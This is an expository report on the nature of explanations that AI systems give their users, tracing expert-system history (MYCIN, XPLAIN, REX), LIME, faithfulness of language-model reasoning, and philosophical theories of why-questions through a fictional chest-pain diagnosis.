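# What Counts as an Explanation from an AI System to Its User

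## The question, the terms and an example

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs and workings of AI systems understandable to people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise as an organised field to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme for it and the European Union adopted a data protection law that the paper says includes a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) starts the history decades earlier, with expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and intelligent tutoring systems, which teach by tracking what a student knows and adapting their help.

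This work has not produced an agreed account of what an explanation is. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), some scholars treat explanations as answers to "why" or "how" questions, some treat them as hypotheses that link causes to effects, and others want them to convey a sense of causality that helps a person make sense of something. The disagreement matters in practice because a system can label a paragraph "Explanation" without helping its reader understand anything better.

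### A man with chest pain

A man in his forties goes to his doctor with chest pain. The doctor enters his details into a program. It returns a diagnosis of probable heart disease, and either the patient or the doctor asks why.

The case is fictional but draws on *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models short patient descriptions and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each patient had heart disease. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, which lacks the usual pattern of pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. His cholesterol, blood pressure and resting ECG are normal, and the ST segment, one part of his heart tracing, is flat. In the paper, the model answered no for him. The paper illustrates its theme with two patients who differ only in age but receive different answers from the model.

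If the verdict were yes, the doctor would have more reason to ask why. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses the records of 1,199 patients aged 35 or over who saw a general practitioner about chest pain. An expert panel decided that coronary heart disease was the cause in 135 of them, about one in nine, so a doctor who reads "probably" will want to know what set this man apart.

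The program might respond with a log, hundreds of pages long, of every step it took between reading his record and printing the verdict. It might instead tell him only that the answer would have been no if he were under forty. Or it might start a conversation in which a few questions show that he thought his normal cholesterol ruled out heart disease, and the rest of the conversation addresses that belief. Or, on the way home, he might tell his wife correctly and in his own words why the program flagged him.

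Each of these could reasonably be called an explanation. The log records every step, but he cannot read it. The fact about his age is easy to grasp but tells him little about why age should count. The conversation addresses his particular difficulty, and another patient would need a different conversation. The program plays no part in the retelling to his wife, which seems more like proof that someone has explained something than like an explanation, though a teacher might well say it is the only one of the four she cares about.

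The *explanandum* is the thing that needs explaining, here the verdict. The *explanans* is whatever someone offers to explain it, such as the log or the fact about his age. The *explainer* is the party that gives the explanation, and the *explainee* is the person who receives it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) points out that the explaining system and the explained system can be different machines. In its running example, a smart-home app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. People can also switch roles. The doctor is the explainee while she reads the printout and becomes the explainer when she talks to her patient.

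### Product and process

In *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2012) distinguishes explanation as a product from explanation as a process. The product is a proposition or judgment, typically in words, that addresses a request for an explanation. The process is the mental activity aimed at producing one, whether or not it succeeds. She writes that philosophers' theories mostly concern the product, while experiments have examined both. She also suggests that an explanation may affect people differently depending on whether they generate it themselves, which involves both process and product, or receive it from someone else, which involves only the product.

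The log and the fact about age are both products, but they differ greatly in size, and Lombrozo has terms for this difference too. In her example, Carl orders carrot cake instead of chocolate cake. "Carrot cake is his favourite" is normally enough of an explanation, although the causes of his choice go back, in principle, to the origin of the universe. She calls the short answer a *selected* explanation and the whole causal structure behind it the *complete* one. The fact about the man's age is a selected explanation. The log is meant to be complete but isn't, because it begins when the program reads his record and so omits how the program came to give age any weight. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) reserves the term "model" explanations for accounts that include how a system arose from its training data, and finds that XAI researchers have largely forgotten them.

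Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer XAI, accepts the distinction but argues that explanation involves two processes, one cognitive and one social. In the cognitive process, somebody works out the causes of an event and picks a few of them as the explanation, which is the product. The explainer then uses this product in the social process, conveying knowledge to the explainee, generally in some interaction, until the explainee has enough information to understand the causes.

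An explanation given to the man with chest pain can therefore fail in two ways. The program, or an engineer who examines it, may be wrong about what drove the verdict. Or the finding may be correct, but the man may take "had you been under forty" to mean that a healthier life would have saved him. Zhong (2026) presents *GFGE*, a framework for describing how XAI methods generate explanations, and treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question that is not settled by making information about the model visible.

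Definitions of "explanation" differ on whether it must succeed in helping the explainee understand. A text that addresses the request is a product in Lombrozo's sense even if no reader understands it. Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding, which excludes such a text. *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* requires an "apparently successful attempt" to increase understanding, so attempts that only seem to have worked also count. To avoid settling the question by definition, this report uses *delivered explanation* for a finished text, image or list that a user receives with no further exchange, whatever its effect, and *explaining* for the activity of bringing a particular person to understand something.

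### The program or the heart

The man's "why?" is ambiguous. If he wants to know why the program returned that verdict, the explanandum is the program's output. If he wants to know why he would have heart disease, the explanandum is a matter of medicine, and a cardiologist could answer him without having seen the program. Programs that teach nearly always answer questions about the subject matter. When one of them explains a step in a proof, the explanandum is the mathematics, and the student doesn't need to know how the program computed its sentences.

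Miller, drawing on the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, notes that anyone who asks a why-question presupposes a fact and wants the reason for it. If he asks "Why do I have heart disease?", he presupposes that he has it. If the program is wrong, that question has no true answer, however fluent the reply. "Why did the program return that verdict?" has a true answer whether or not the program is right, and it may be the more useful question when the program is wrong.

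In XAI, "explanation" generally refers to "understanding how a model works, not how the world works", as Afroogh and colleagues put it. The text that language models produce blurs this distinction. The explanation that Mayne and colleagues print for the man of 40 to 50 reads like a doctor's note: non-anginal pain makes heart disease less likely, normal cholesterol and blood pressure are reassuring, and being male and middle-aged raises the baseline risk. Nearly every statement in it concerns medicine rather than the model. The researchers still use such explanations as evidence about the model, by checking whether a second language model predicts the first one's verdicts on similar patients better with the explanation than without it.

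A note like that could be medically sound even if the program reached its verdict because of some quirk in the patient records it was trained on. A report of that quirk would accurately describe the program, but the man would learn nothing about his heart from it. A cardiologist can check the medicine by reading the note, but to check whether the note describes how the program reached its verdict, somebody has to run the program again on altered inputs or look inside it.

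*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily evidence about one explanandum could be mistaken for evidence about the other. It studies software that flags fake online reviews. A common XAI technique highlights the words that counted most in the software's decision, but fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlights mean little to a shopper. The team interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, found that they look for things like details of personal experience and a coherent story, and had a language model write explanations in those terms. In a comparison with 166 participants, the written explanations did better than highlighting on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

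The ratings are decent evidence that people prefer an account of what makes a review look fake to a map of word weights. They do not show that the software looked for experiential detail. People could have given the same ratings even if it had not, and the gain in persuasiveness would then be a drawback. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general point that until somebody specifies the target of an explanation, nothing determines what it has to be right about or which evidence would count against it.

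Some findings from research on tutoring systems probably apply to explainable AI, since both involve explaining something to a person. *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers learned a great deal from tutoring systems about explanation that is directly relevant to explainable AI. For instance, findings about how to notice a confused student may help a program notice a confused patient. But each such application needs its own argument, because students who learn algebra from a program's explanations may have no idea when the program is likely to be wrong, and an explanation that lets an observer predict a program's answers may teach no algebra.

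### One decision or the whole system

"Under forty, the answer would have been no" is a *local* explanation because it concerns this verdict on this patient. A *global* explanation describes how the system works in general, such as which features it weighs most heavily across all patients. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) distinguishes explanations of a single data record from explanations of an entire dataset. Miller prefers the term "everyday" explanation for the local kind and concentrates on it, arguing that users lose trust more from failing to understand the particular decisions and behaviour they observe than from lacking a general theory.

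A local explanation can be true and still mislead anyone who generalises from it. Age may have decided the result for a man whose other readings were middling, but make no difference for a seventy-year-old woman with severe symptoms. The risk is greatest when the explanation is based on observing the system's behaviour from outside. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* notes that such an explanation may hold only around one decision or in one region of the possible cases, although some are meant to apply to every case.

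The man can manage with the local explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs the global one. His doctor needs something of both, because she will soon be seeing another patient. Mueller and colleagues list this difference among the things that evaluations of XAI have to consider. It matters because a user may understand the reasons for one verdict and still be very bad at predicting the next.

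Explanations of a subject have the same two levels. Lombrozo notes that philosophers often distinguish explanations of particular events from explanations of laws. Similarly, a mathematics student can see why one step of a proof holds without knowing when the method behind it applies.

### Two meanings of "self-explanation"

In XAI, a "self-explanation" is what a language model writes about its own answer. Afroogh and colleagues define the term that way in their glossary, and Mayne and colleagues use it that way throughout. In education, self-explanation means students explaining material to themselves. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) reviews experiments in which people learned more from texts or worked examples by doing this. The largest and most reliable gains came on transfer problems, which go beyond what the learner has studied. In one experiment, third-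 and fifth-grade pupils practised problems such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __. Pupils prompted to self-explain were later more likely to solve transfer problems that involved subtraction.

So the "self" in "self-explanation" is a different party in each field. In XAI a system explains itself to the user, while in education a person explains arithmetic to themselves. Mueller and colleagues, however, use the educational sense in a report for DARPA's XAI programme, warning that experiments tacitly impose "the burden of self-explanation" on the user. *EXAIT*, by Ogata, Flanagan and colleagues, pairs students' self-explanation with explainable AI in a single project on educational software.

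From here on, "self-explanation" means only the learner's activity. The term for what a language model writes about its own answer is "the model's explanation of its own answer", which is clumsier but hard to misread.

### Four views and four questions

On one view, an explanation of an output is a true account of how the system reached it, so the log qualifies if it is accurate, but a reassuring story does not. On another, an explanation answers a particular person's question, usually about why one thing happened instead of another. The fact about age may answer that question even if the log cannot. A more demanding view holds that the system and user achieve an explanation together, as the system finds out what the user is missing and adjusts its help. The conversation is the best example of this. Teachers tend to think an explanation has succeeded when the learner can do something new.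 Being able to restate the reason would be some evidence that the user had reached that point, but being able to work out what the program would output for his younger brother would be better evidence.

A single reply to the man could satisfy all four views, or only some of them. How often the views disagree about a reply depends on facts that experiments can establish.

Do language models' explanations of their own answers match how the models behave? If they mostly do not, then on the true-account view a chatbot that gives its reasons is seldom explaining its output, even if users find the reasons helpful. Do explanations help people judge a system's answers, or do they make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong? A text that fully satisfied the man would still do him more harm than good if it led him to accept a mistaken diagnosis. Does a conversation explain better than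 a fixed text with the same content? On the joint view it should, at least for people whose difficulty the text does not address. Do people learn from AI systems' explanations, or do they learn more by explaining things themselves? If they learn more by explaining, a program might help the man most by asking for his answer before giving its own.

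## Explanation as a true account of how the system reached its output

Suppose the program flagged the man with chest pain because he is over forty, but its printed explanation cites his flat ST segment. A cardiologist might find that reason sound. The man has a second heart tracing, which comes back normal, but the program returns the same result because it never relied on the tracing. An engineer who thinks the program flags too many men like him changes how it handles ST segments, and it keeps flagging them. His doctor learns to distrust the program on patients with unusual tracings, when she should be checking its results for patients over forty.

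If an explanation must be a true account of how the system reached its output, the ST segment does not explain the verdict, because a reason explains an output only if it helped produce it. A reason that played no part may still justify the output by giving good grounds for believing it, or it may only reassure the user. Only the causes show what would have to change for the output to change, which people need to know to contest a decision or repair a system.

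Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a lender who tells a loan applicant that her income was too low. The lender respects her right to an explanation only if her income actually led to the refusal, however sensible low income might be as a reason to refuse. Fleisher adds that the applicant must also be in a position to understand the reason.

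The argument is weaker for people who only want to rely on a system. A doctor can rely on a program with a good record without knowing how it works, as she does a thermometer. But that record is little help with a patient unlike any in it. Swartout (1983) observes in *XPLAIN* that expert systems run on rules of thumb, which can fail in unusual cases, and that an account of the methods can help a user notice when she is using the system beyond its expertise.

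### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, came close to meeting this standard. Its medical knowledge was mostly if-then rules that its builders got from experts, and it worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about an organism's identity. If it could not yet settle one of a rule's conditions, that condition became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded this process in a "history tree". Each goal had a node listing the rules MYCIN had tried, which had succeeded and why the others had failed.

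MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in code, the rule behind the program's current question. The team realised that doctors could use the rule in English, and Randall Davis later replaced the command with WHY and added HOW. A 1973 essay by Gorry greatly influenced the team. He wanted medical programs to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert could correct them.

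In the dialogue that Scott and colleagues present, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. Because "why" could mean several things, MYCIN first restates the question as it has interpreted it. It then names the goal one level up, determining the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, which connects the question to that goal. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes up another level, to the goal of identifying the organism, and prints Rule 003,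 which uses the category to infer the identity.

The HOW command goes down the tree instead of up. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program reports that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and cites her answer to question 11.

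HOW could also reveal a weakness that the first WHY did not, since the first WHY showed only the strength of Rule 037, which was 0.8. MYCIN multiplied a rule's strength by the certainty of its least certain condition. It was only 0.8 certain that the organism was facultative, so the rule could support the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In these exchanges, the user enters WHY to find out why MYCIN is asking a question. The man with chest pain, who wants to know why the program thinks he has heart disease, would need HOW. In another example, a doctor asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is *E. coli*. MYCIN lists her earlier answer, which gave that identification a certainty of 0.3, and three rules that raised the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. An accurate answer had to list them all because no single rule produced the conclusion.

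These answers were reliable because MYCIN generated them from the same rules that it ran. Other programs used canned text, which a programmer wrote in advance and attached to parts of the code. Swartout points out that a programmer can change the code and forget to update the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. A translation of the rule itself cannot go out of date like that. However, MYCIN's explanation routines could read the rules but not the code of the interpreter that applied them. The programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines, and that part could have gone out of date just as canned text does.

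### A complete trace without the reason

The doctor learns from Rule 037 that an infection caught outside hospital points towards one family of bacteria, but not why. Typing WHY or HOW cannot give her the reason, because the program does not contain it. William Clancey had the same problem when he tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules with a program called GUIDON. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls the missing information "support knowledge", the mechanism or association that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions.

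Swartout found the problem in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug whose helpful dose is not far below its poisonous one. When a user asked how the program checked for sensitivity due to calcium, it printed its procedure. If the patient's serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00. This account is accurate and complete, but it omits the medical reason for the step. Calcium and digitalis both increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.

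Some of the program's accounts were harder to follow because they included the code's internal record-keeping. In its account of how it checked one patient's thyroid function, several steps only added items to internal lists or removed them. Swartout thought these steps were more likely to confuse a doctor than to enlighten one.

Medical users asked for the missing reasons. In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program while he answered their questions himself. Some asked about its methods, which an English translation of the code could have explained. Others wanted a justification, including one who asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. He did no formal analysis, so the trials show that such questions come up but not how often.

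This is a problem for the true-account view, which seems to exclude the reason the doctor wants. Facts about automaticity had no effect while the program ran, and it would have cut the dose just the same if the physiology were false. Strictly, then, the physiology did not help to produce the output. Swartout's solution was to look at how the program was written. The physiology had guided whoever wrote the rule, so it was among the causes of the program even though it was not a step in it. He compares an expert system to a recipe, which a cook can follow to make a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

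### XPLAIN and the programmer's reasons

Programs do not normally contain the reasons their programmers wrote them as they did, so Swartout built XPLAIN to automate the programming. XPLAIN starts from an abstract goal, "Administer Digitalis", and divides it into more and more specific goals until it reaches basic operations. To do this it uses a *domain model*, which contains facts about cause and effect, such as that high calcium, low potassium and a high level of digitalis each increase automaticity. It also uses *domain principles*, which contain general know-how. One principle, which applies to any drug, is to check for any finding that would make the drug's dangerous effects worse and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

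To turn this principle into code, XPLAIN searches the domain model for findings that fit. A finding must contribute to the same danger as too much of the drug, its effect must at least add to the drug's effect, and it cannot be the excess of the drug itself. High calcium and low potassium both fit. XPLAIN writes a check for each and stores the match that led to it. When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the program uses that record to answer. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer by analogy with potassium.

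The doctor still gets a true account, but it goes back further than MYCIN's and covers how the program was written. The reasons it gives may be bad. If someone puts a false causal link into the domain model, XPLAIN will base a check on that link and accurately report having done so. Other reasons are never recorded. XPLAIN gets any numerical weights the program needs from the developer, so a doctor may learn why high calcium calls for a lower dose but not why a particular number is the right one.

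### Reconstructive explanation

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thinks they suit the engineers who build such systems better than the people who use them. Wick and Thompson (1992) had already proposed a more radical solution in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. They argue that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the program's line of reasoning substantially and add information. Their prototype, REX, treats explanation as a separate problem with its own solution. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how it works. The expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones to pass on. Another module then searches a separate body of explanatory knowledge for concepts that justify those clues, and the last step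 puts the result into natural language.

Wick distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the program followed, from the line of explanation, which the user receives. The line of explanation only has to make plausible connections between some elements of the line of reasoning. If the program's strategy is too complicated for a user, he suggests that the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand. In defense of this, he points out that human experts forget many details of how they solved a problem and, when asked, rebuild an account from partial memories and textbook knowledge. He thinks this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good.

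People who hold the true-account view can accept everything Wick says about human experts and still reject the conclusion. A surgeon's rebuilt account of an operation may be an excellent lesson in surgery and still misreport what she did. When a program is right for the usual reasons, the difference may not matter much to the user. When it has gone wrong, an explainer that looks for a plausible route to the answer may well find one, making the user less likely to notice the mistake. Wick does describe a way such an explainer could help find mistakes. If it tries to justify a rule that the system has learned from experience, it may turn up exceptions that the learning process missed. This works only if the explainer can report that it found no justification.

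### Surrogates, reasoning traces and the inside of the network

A deep neural network's behavior comes from training, which adjusts the strengths of the connections between simple units, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Some networks have hundreds of billions of these connections. An engineer could record every calculation behind an output and still not know what most of the units contribute.

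One way round this is to build a simpler model that imitates the network and to explain the network by means of the imitation, or *surrogate*. The standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. For a network *f* and a patient *x*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

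The candidates for *g* are readable models, usually weighted sums of a few features. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, perhaps one with a lower age and another with higher cholesterol, and runs the network on each. L measures how badly *g* imitates the network on these copies. It is typically a sum of the squared differences between their answers, each weighted by πₓ, which shrinks as a copy becomes less like the patient. A disagreement about an eighty-year-old with a very abnormal tracing therefore hardly changes L. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that *g* uses. The explanation is the set of weights in the chosen model, perhaps a large one for age and one near zero for cholesterol.

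LIME's output is meant to describe how the network's answers respond to changes in the input, for cases near this one, not the steps inside the network. This is the basis of what Fleisher calls the rationalization objection, which holds that the surrogate can only rationalize what the network did, because it computes something quite different and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientists often gain understanding from inaccurate models. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. On his account, an explanation gives information about causal patterns, in which changing one thing reliably changes another, and a model can get such a pattern right while misrepresenting the mechanism behind it.

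One of Fleisher's examples supports him well. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and found that it was using the snow in the pictures. LIME identified the cause an engineer would need to know about without reproducing any of the classifier's internal steps, so the true-account view should not insist on a copy of the mechanism. Still, a physicist who ignores air resistance has a fair idea of when it matters. A patient who reads that his age counted heavily has no idea how different another patient would have to be before the surrogate stopped matching the network. Fleisher notes that LIME warns its user if it cannot find a reasonably faithful surrogate, which helps with the worst cases.

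A language model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before its answer, looks more like MYCIN's history tree. But MYCIN could reach a conclusion only by applying a rule or accepting the doctor's word, and the tree recorded it each time. A language model produces every word by a computation that does not appear in the text. The words it has already written are inputs to that computation, so a sentence about normal cholesterol may have influenced the verdict, but the model might have given the same verdict without it. Researchers therefore have to test whether the trace is a true account of why the model gave its answer, for instance by changing the sentence about cholesterol and seeing whether the verdict changes.

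Interpretability research studies a model's internal computation directly. A researcher might find a pattern of activity in the network that rises with the patient's age. This alone shows only that the network carries information about age, which it may never use. If suppressing the pattern changes the verdict, she has evidence that the pattern helped produce the verdict, which is the kind of evidence the true-account view requires. She still has to describe the pattern in words, and "age" might be only the closest word available. Fleisher warns that the features a network tracks are likely to seem inscrutable or oddly defined to people, even after researchers have identified them.

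### Accounts that are true but unusable

The man with chest pain can do nothing with a log of several hundred pages. Users of expert systems had a milder form of his problem. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, complains that early traces followed the structure of the knowledge base instead of one that users could easily follow. They were long and repetitive, gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview, and ignored what the user already knew. He concludes that they helped engineers with debugging but were of limited value to most users. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on the system's conclusion or refute it. By that measure, a true account that the man cannot read is no more useful to him than no account at all.

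Defenders of the true-account view can reply that editing can make an accurate record easier to use, but it can't make a plausible story accurate unless somebody goes back to the system to find out what happened. Some work on traces supports this. BLAH, a system from 1980, removed from its trace whatever the user was assumed to know already and broke complicated explanations into smaller linked ones. XPLAIN marked steps according to the kind of user who would want to see them, so that an explanation for a doctor could leave out the record-keeping. Such cuts leave every remaining statement true, although a reader may draw a false conclusion from them.

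A true account cannot always be found first and simplified for the user later. The Digitalis Advisor's trace did not include automaticity, so nobody could have edited it into an account of automaticity, and Swartout had to generate the program in a new way to obtain the reason. LIME adds a penalty for complexity to its measure of error, so it gives up some accuracy for readability from the start. A designer who considers the user only at the end may find nothing usable to extract from the system.

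A doctor or an auditor may be able to interpret a true account that is too technical for the patient, but their expertise will not help if the account is false of the system. Faithfulness to how the system works therefore seems necessary for anyone who wants to contest or repair its output, though the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s show that it is not enough. It is necessary only when the explanation is meant to account for the system's output rather than the condition of the patient's heart. Even then, the true-account view gives the patient no way to choose among the factors behind the output. His age, his sex and thousands of earlier patients' records may all have helped to produce it, and a true account could start with any of them.

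## Explanation as an answer to one person's question

Which factor should come first depends on what the man wants to know. If he wonders why the program flagged him today but cleared him five years ago, when he had the same pain, the answer may be that he has since turned forty. If he wonders why it flagged him and not his wife, who is his age and has the same readings, the answer may be his sex. Both answers are true of the same verdict, but neither helps someone who asked the other question. Philosophers who take a *pragmatic* view of explanation conclude that a fact explains a verdict only as an answer to somebody's question about it.

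### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

The most exact version of this idea comes from Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is an answer rather than a proposition or an argument, and he represents the question behind it as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the proposition that the asker wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the *relevance relation*, which specifies the kind of reason the asker wants. The answer depends on X. Eve's offer of an apple may explain why Adam ate an apple rather than a pear, but someone who asks why he ate it rather than refusing it may want to know his motives. The answer also depends on R. If someone asks why blood circulates, the answer is that the heart pumps it if she wants a mechanism, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues if she wants a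 function.

The relevance relation R can even reverse an explanation. A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow. In van Fraassen's story, a man builds a tower just high enough that at every sunset its shadow covers the terrace where he first declared his love to a maid he later killed. For someone who asks about the builder's motives, the length of the shadow explains the tower's height.

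Suppose the program that examined the man with chest pain can return "no disease", "probable heart disease" or "angina", which it reserves for pain with the usual pattern. It returns "probable heart disease". If his doctor asks why it returned that rather than "no disease", a correct answer is that he is over forty. If she asks why it returned that rather than "angina", his age doesn't explain the result, because many men over forty get "angina" too. The correct answer is that his pain lacks the usual pattern. That would be a bad answer to her first question, because the lack of that pattern makes heart disease less likely.

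In van Fraassen's theory, a direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, and A is true. A must also bear the relation R to P and its alternatives. Van Fraassen judges separately how good the answer is, by asking how probable A is given accepted background knowledge, how far A favours P over its alternatives, and whether another answer does better.

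His example of favouring also involves heart disease. In an invented population, smokers exercise more than other people and get the disease no more often than people in general. Among people who exercise, the risk is 1 in 8 overall and 1 in 6 for smokers. Among those who don't, it is 3 in 4 overall, and every smoker has the disease. Tom must belong to one of these groups, and smokers are at higher risk in both, so "because he smokes" does favour his having the disease, even though the rates for the whole population make it look like a poor explanation.

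A better answer can also make another one irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, but only because women tended to apply to departments with low admission rates. Once we know that one applicant, Janet, applied to the history department, her sex doesn't help explain why the university rejected her. Similarly, a medical program might flag more patients from one clinic only because that clinic's patients are older.

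Van Fraassen has no formula for combining these criteria and says he is less confident of them than of the rest of the theory. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon found that the theory does not adequately restrict which relations can count as the relevance relation, R. If the asker wants an astrological reason, "because he is a Scorpio" seems to be a direct answer. Van Fraassen can reply that it is a very bad one because, according to accepted science, star signs do not change the odds. That defence works only if the background knowledge is good, and he says that this knowledge depends on the questioner and audience.

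### Achinstein and the act of explaining

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) begins with the act of explaining and treats the explanation as its product. His theory is *illocutionary*, meaning that it concerns what a person does in saying something, such as promising or warning. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) describes explaining, on this kind of view, as an attempt to produce understanding in someone else by answering questions. The doctor is explaining the verdict if she says "You're over forty" so that the man will understand it, but not if she says the same words to correct his date of birth on a form.

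This makes it hard to say whether a program ever explains anything. If explaining requires an intention to make somebody understand, a program without intentions can at most supply words that its designer or the doctor uses to explain. Van Fraassen draws a related distinction in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the book that contains his theory of why-questions, between asserting that Newton's theory explains the tides and using the theory to explain them.

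Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation both men opposed, wanted a concept of explanation that, like the concept of mathematical proof, did not depend on who was asking. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that Achinstein's theory does not undermine Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanation. The comparison with proof is a good one, since a proof is valid even if nobody in the class can follow it. But a student who asks why a step holds may already accept that the proof is valid, and repeating it would not answer her question.

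### How people select causes

Philosophers argue that explanations depend on questions, and Miller reviews psychological evidence that this is true of everyday explanations. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event being explained the *fact* and the alternative the asker has in mind the *foil*. Lipton's "Difference Condition" says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller applies this to an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The pictured animal's five eyes can explain why the program labelled it "fly" rather than "beetle", because beetles in the program's scheme have two eyes, but its six legs cannot, because flies and beetles both have six.

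An explainer who knows the foil can therefore leave out most causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people two versions of that story and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People more often wished away the victim's route home when it was unusual, and his early departure when he had left early but taken his normal route. Similarly, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people prefer to explain it by the seals because oxygen is present at every launch.

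Hilton treats explanation as a kind of conversation, governed by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk: say only what you believe, say as much as is necessary and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. An explainer who follows them leaves out causes that the listener already knows. Miller concludes that a program that extracts and displays a chain of causes has attributed causes but has not necessarily explained anything.

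However, people often ask only "why?" without stating the foil. Miller suggests that a system could ask for the foil or guess it, perhaps by assuming that the person wants a contrast with the normal case. If a program judges a patient to be at risk of glaucoma, it could then tell her how she differs from typical people without that diagnosis. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and that such questions call for an unbroken chain of causes, which an auditor may want too.

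Short, selected answers may also be a poor way to learn how a system works. Miller reports a study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained a program's song recommendations to people, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. People understood how the program behaved most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort. Most of the other experiments Miller describes concern accidents, illnesses and human actions, so they are better evidence of what people expect from an explanation than of what they need from one about software.

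*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a nurse-scheduling program built on Miller's and Grice's principles. A user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has 3 February off. The program then adds a rule forbidding that day off, recomputes the schedule and checks which policies the new schedule breaks. It answers that any other arrangement would violate the policy of giving Zelda Saturday as her first day off. When the researchers showed 12 people two such answers, three wanted more information about one and five about the other.

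### Counterfactual explanations

The scheduling program changes the outcome and looks at what would follow. A *counterfactual explanation* changes the input instead. For a program f and a patient's record x, it is the altered record x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here y′ is the output the person hoped for or expected, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 for automated decisions under European data protection law.

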